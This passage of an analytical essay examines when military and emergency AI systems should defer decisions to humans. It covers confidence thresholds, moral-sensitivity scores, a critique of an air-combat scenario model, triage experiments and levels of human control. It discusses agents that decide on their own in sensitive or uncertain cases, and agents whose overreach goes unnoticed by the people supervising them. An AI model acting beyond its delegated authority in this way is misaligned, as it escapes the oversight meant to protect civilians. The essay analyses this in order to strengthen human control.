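If a mistake is 1,000 times as bad as an interruption and the person never errs, the model should defer unless it is at least 99.9 per cent sure. If the person errs with probability *e*, the threshold falls to 1 − *e* − *c*/*C*, where *c* is the harm from an interruption and *C* is the harm from a mistake. With an error rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is 94.9 per cent. Choosing a sensible threshold therefore requires knowing how well people decide the deferred cases.

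The rule also depends on *p*, the model's own estimate, which may be badly wrong. For example, the neural network in the robot-arm governor had a final validation error of nearly 1.75. If that is on the usual logarithmic scale, the network must have given many of its wrong answers a probability of around 99 per cent, so a 95 per cent threshold would have let them through.

A model that defers to a person only when its confidence is low won't defer when it is confidently mistaken. If a governor at Kunduz had accepted the ground controller's report that the nine men were hostile, it would probably not have referred the decision to anyone. Raising the confidence threshold catches more of the mistakes a model is unsure about, but may not catch a hospital that it has classified as a barracks with high confidence.

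A hybrid could also defer to a person when its sources or components disagree. At Kunduz, the coordinates and the description disagreed, so a rule requiring deferral whenever two sources conflict would have stopped the attack for review, however confident the model was. The rule would not help when both sources contain the same mistake.

### Thresholds for moral sensitivity

A model can also defer according to how morally serious a decision is. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tested this in simulated firefighting. They asked firefighters in Rotterdam which facts mattered most, then had 54 people rate how morally sensitive various situations were. A regression turned the ratings into formulas. For the choice between searching for victims and fighting the fire, the formula was:

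*M* = 0.37 + *V* + 0.002*R* + 0.39*L*

*V* is 0 if there are no victims, 3.74 if the number is unknown, 4.63 for one victim and 4.65 for several. *R* is the number of minutes before the building may collapse, and *L* is 1 if nobody has found the source of the fire. The raters became uncomfortable with a machine making the decision once the score reached about 4.2. Verhagen and colleagues therefore built a cautious agent that handed decisions to a person when the score was above 3.5, and a more autonomous one that did so only above 5.

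The table applies the formula to a building with 100 minutes left and an undiscovered source.

| Victims, according to the agent | *M* | Cautious agent | More autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several | 5.61 | Hands over | Hands over |
| Unknown | 4.70 | Hands over | Decides |
| None | 0.96 | Decides | Decides |

If an agent wrongly believed that the building was empty, the score would fall from 5.61 to 0.96 and neither version would ask for help. If the more autonomous agent doesn't know whether anyone is inside, it decides for itself (middle row). That is also worrying in a weapon, because a careful officer would most want to be asked in that situation.

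A threshold of this kind would be hard to transfer to combat. Almost every decision to kill is morally sensitive, so a system with a low threshold would refer nearly all of them to a person, and raising the threshold would mean classing some killings as routine.

### Sorting 38 air-combat scenarios

*A Combat Scenario-Based Model for Quantifying Ethical Decision‑Making in Military AI* (2025), a conference paper with South Korean government funding, describes a scoring model meant to sort an AI fighter pilot's decisions before a mission. It applies the model to 38 situations.

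The model uses three scores. The first is a national ethics score, based on principles from the United States, the European Union, South Korea and China. China has not published principles for military AI, so the researchers assume that its 2021 civilian norms, which include national security and centralised control, apply. The second is a legal score covering military necessity, proportionality, distinction, unnecessary suffering and honour. The third is a tactical score for situational awareness, urgency, survivability and compatibility with allies. The model multiplies the national and legal scores by a tactical adjustment, then combines the two products, using a weight *δ* to balance them.

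Multiplying by a tactical factor is a questionable way to represent the law, because the ban on attacking civilians is equally strong whatever an aircraft's chance of survival.

The researchers ran the model with 100 parameter combinations for each of the two products, 1,000 sets of random tactical values and seven values of *δ*. They then sorted the scenarios largely by how much the results varied. The paper recommends autonomous decisions in the six stable scenarios and says that "Human-in-the-loop can be minimized". For the unstable ones, it recommends involving people and suggests that a system should be able to defer the decision.

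But a stable score can still be wrong. A program that gave every attack a score of 0.5 would be perfectly stable. The variation in the model's scores measures how much they depend on the chosen inputs, and the paper does not compare any of the scores with human judgements.

Some of the stability may also be a result of averaging. The description suggests that the tactical score is a weighted sum of four variables, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If they vary independently and have weights *φ*₁ to *φ*₄, the standard deviation of the sum is:

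0.1 × √(*φ*₁² + *φ*₂² + *φ*₃² + *φ*₄²)

This is 0.05 with four equal weights of 0.25, and 0.1 if one variable has all the weight. A scenario with balanced weights would therefore look twice as stable, even if people found it much harder to judge. The paper does describe its stable group as having balanced weights and its unstable group as having one dominant weight. It also reports that the combined score varied least when *δ* was near 0.5, and presents this as the best balance between national ethics and law. But averaging two scores that vary by similar amounts normally gives the least variation near equal weights, whatever the scores measure.

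The sorting table, as reprinted by In Compliance magazine, is hard to trust for other reasons. It lists a limited airstrike in a populated area and the decision to shut down an AI weapon as suitable for autonomy, but lists choosing a route home after a mechanical failure as needing a person. Of these three decisions, most officers would surely prefer to delegate the route.

The table also conflicts with the text. It lists scenario 31, escorting a civilian aircraft under threat, as stable, although the text reports particularly high variation in its legal score and a low national ethics score. It lists a pre-emptive strike on a command centre as unstable, although the text describes that strike's legal score as consistent. The table's use of the combined score could explain some of these differences, but the paper says that stable scenarios behave similarly on both components, which doesn't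 fit scenario 31.

Four scenarios are missing from the table: the response to a friendly-fire incident (29), a simultaneous attack and airspace conflict (30), choosing targets in a coalition strike (33) and recognising an enemy's surrender gesture (38). The paper says all 38 scenarios were classified, so this may be an editing error, but the table still gives no guidance on surrender.

A better way to sort the scenarios would be to give officers several detailed versions of each and measure how often they agreed. The expert survey on proportionality suggests they would disagree about many airstrikes near civilians. A model that decided those strikes alone but left the choice of route home to a person would then fail the test, even if its scores were stable.

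### What the person does with a deferred case

If a model does hand over the right cases, people must still decide them. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) studied how people do this in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, using a simulated pandemic instead of combat. Seven health professionals decided whether each patient should go to intensive care, a general ward or home. There were too few beds, and untreated patients got worse while they waited. Each participant handled 16 patients alone, then took a new set under each of three designs for working with an artificial agent.

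- **Advice.** The agent recommended a decision and the person made it.
- **Deferral.** The agent kept the cases it considered routine and handed over the moral ones. The person could change this division.
- **Supervision.** The agent decided every case according to values the person had stated beforehand, and the person could only watch.

Participants generally preferred the advice design because they felt in control. But when the advice contradicted their own view, many took this as a sign to change their decision. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best". The advice actually came from ten non-experts whom the researchers had asked to assign care.

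Under the deferral design, the agent scored each patient by the severity of their symptoms, then added or subtracted a quarter of a point for each social factor the participant had chosen to prioritise, such as having children. It left the choice between two patients to a person if they had the same score and only one bed remained. A preference about children could therefore put two equally ill patients half a point apart, and the agent would treat the choice between them as routine. Van der Waa and colleagues warn that if the agent misjudges which cases are moral and also explains itself badly, people will not notice that it is making decisions it was never designed to make.

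Participants liked being able to overrule the agent, but most found it hard to keep track of what was happening. The agent's decisions used up beds, which changed the options for the patients it had handed over. Two participants, who said the explanations took too long to read, left patients with the agent without checking. In the supervision design, participants did not feel responsible for the agent's decisions, even though it was following the values they had stated.

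This was a small interview study, and two participants thought the pace was unrealistically fast. *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) followed it with a study of 21 people from outside medicine. Compared with when the agent worked alone, participants kept more control and followed the ethical guidelines more closely when it advised them or when they chose which patients to give it. But they reported less moral strain when the agent made all the decisions. With a weapon, that relief could make people reluctant to take a decision back from the machine.

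People may also fail to notice how much a system is deciding. In the firefighting experiment, Verhagen and colleagues had 72 people work with both agents. The cautious one handed over about 71 per cent of its decisions and the other about 19 per cent, but only 38 people noticed a difference. *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, a Radboud University thesis on a similar triage task, reports that people advised by a biased agent did not correct for the bias.

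More encouragingly, participants took more decisions back from the firefighting agents when the agents listed the possible consequences of each option, especially from the more autonomous agent in sensitive situations. Showing how much each fact had contributed to the sensitivity score did not have this effect. The difference was small, but it suggests that telling an officer "there may be a family inside" will prompt more thought than showing her a chart of the model's calculations.

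None of these experiments involved combat, where there may be even less time. Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones and each faces a decision every ten minutes, or 120 an hour. If the drones deferred to her at the same rate as the more autonomous firefighting agent, she would have just under three minutes for each deferred case. At the cautious agent's rate, she would have about 42 seconds, and the cases would probably arrive in bursts. A more cautious threshold can therefore make human review worse by leaving less time for each case.

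The link to the operator might also fail, as the link to the aircraft did at Kunduz, so the weapon needs a default for when it cannot reach anyone. Holding fire is safer for civilians, but it lets an enemy disable the weapon by jamming the signal. Commanders would therefore be under pressure to let the weapon fire in the cases the model had classified as too difficult to decide.

### Moving judgement into planning

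One response is for people to make the difficult judgements before the mission. Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest that when there is no time or connection, people can keep some control by defining in advance when and how a machine may act. Zurek and colleagues similarly describe delegation as moving the human decision "forward" rather than removing it. They require the commander to know how reliable the system is, predict roughly how it will behave in the field, consider likely enemy countermeasures and limit where and when it operates.

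This gives people time to deliberate, which an operator with 42 seconds for each case doesn't have.

The disadvantage is that planners judge the situation they expect, which may differ from the one the weapon encounters. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, give the example of Israel's Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar. During that time, civilians may arrive, or the enemy may move a mobile radar next to a school. Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise the Dutch government's view that control at the planning stage is enough. Such control may work for a known, fixed target, but it leaves a state unable to act on its duty to protect civilians after launch.

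People planning a strike have time to deliberate but lack the latest facts. If the system defers a decision to a person during the operation, that person can have those facts but often has too little time to weigh them. A planned strike with a final human check combines some of the advantages of both approaches, provided that the person checking knows what the planners assumed and can see whether it still holds.

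### Deciding in advance who decides

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose rules that determine how much control people must keep over each use of a weapon. They adapt a five-level scale.

| Level | Division of the decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it |
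| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a supervisor can stop it |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks using goals set beforehand, with no further human involvement |

Under the proposal, levels 1 and 2 are the default, but states could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses, depending on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Defences that attack only incoming shells and missiles could operate at level 4. Level 3 might be enough for a planned target, with an operator confirming that nothing relevant has changed, or for attacks on combatants in places without civilians, such as the high seas. Learning, swarming and long periods of loitering would be reasons for more human control. Level 5 would be allowed only if the area and time were so limited that the targeting decision clearly belonged to a person.

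Human control is meant to let people prevent a machine's disastrous mistakes, answer for crimes, and make life-and-death decisions themselves. Armed forces have sometimes insisted on it. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, an early version of Britain's Brimstone missile could operate only by finding its own targets, which made it incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force had it modified so that a person could select the target with a laser.

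The main advantage over deferral is that the machine does not determine which cases are hard. A person would have to decide on a limited airstrike in a populated area even if a model's confidence were 99.9 per cent or its score never varied. The disadvantage is that people would also have to handle many easy cases, which could leave them less time for the hard ones.

A human decision at level 2 or 3 can still be superficial. Amoroso and Tamburrini recognise that people trust machines too much, particularly when their only role is to override decisions the machine has already made. They ask for training and understandable explanations, but the triage participants mostly ignored explanations under pressure. An army would therefore need to test whether its operators catch planted errors at the pace of combat, and reduce the number of attacks per operator until they do.

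A hybrid could work within such a scheme. Fixed rules would determine which attacks always need a person's decision. The model could add attacks to that list when its confidence was low or its sources conflicted, but it could not remove any. If nobody responded to a request for a decision, the weapon would hold fire. The scheme would still miss confident mistakes where the rules let the weapon act alone, so the rules could allow that only where such mistakes are unlikely to kill civilians.

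Current policy is less strict. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini write that the earlier version allowed supervised weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as the weapons did not select people as targets, but that senior officials could authorise exceptions. At the UN talks in Geneva, states have endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. As of 2021, they had not agreed what control this requires, and the United States and other military powers were resisting a binding treaty. States later gave the negotiating group until late 2026 to work out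 the elements of a possible agreement.
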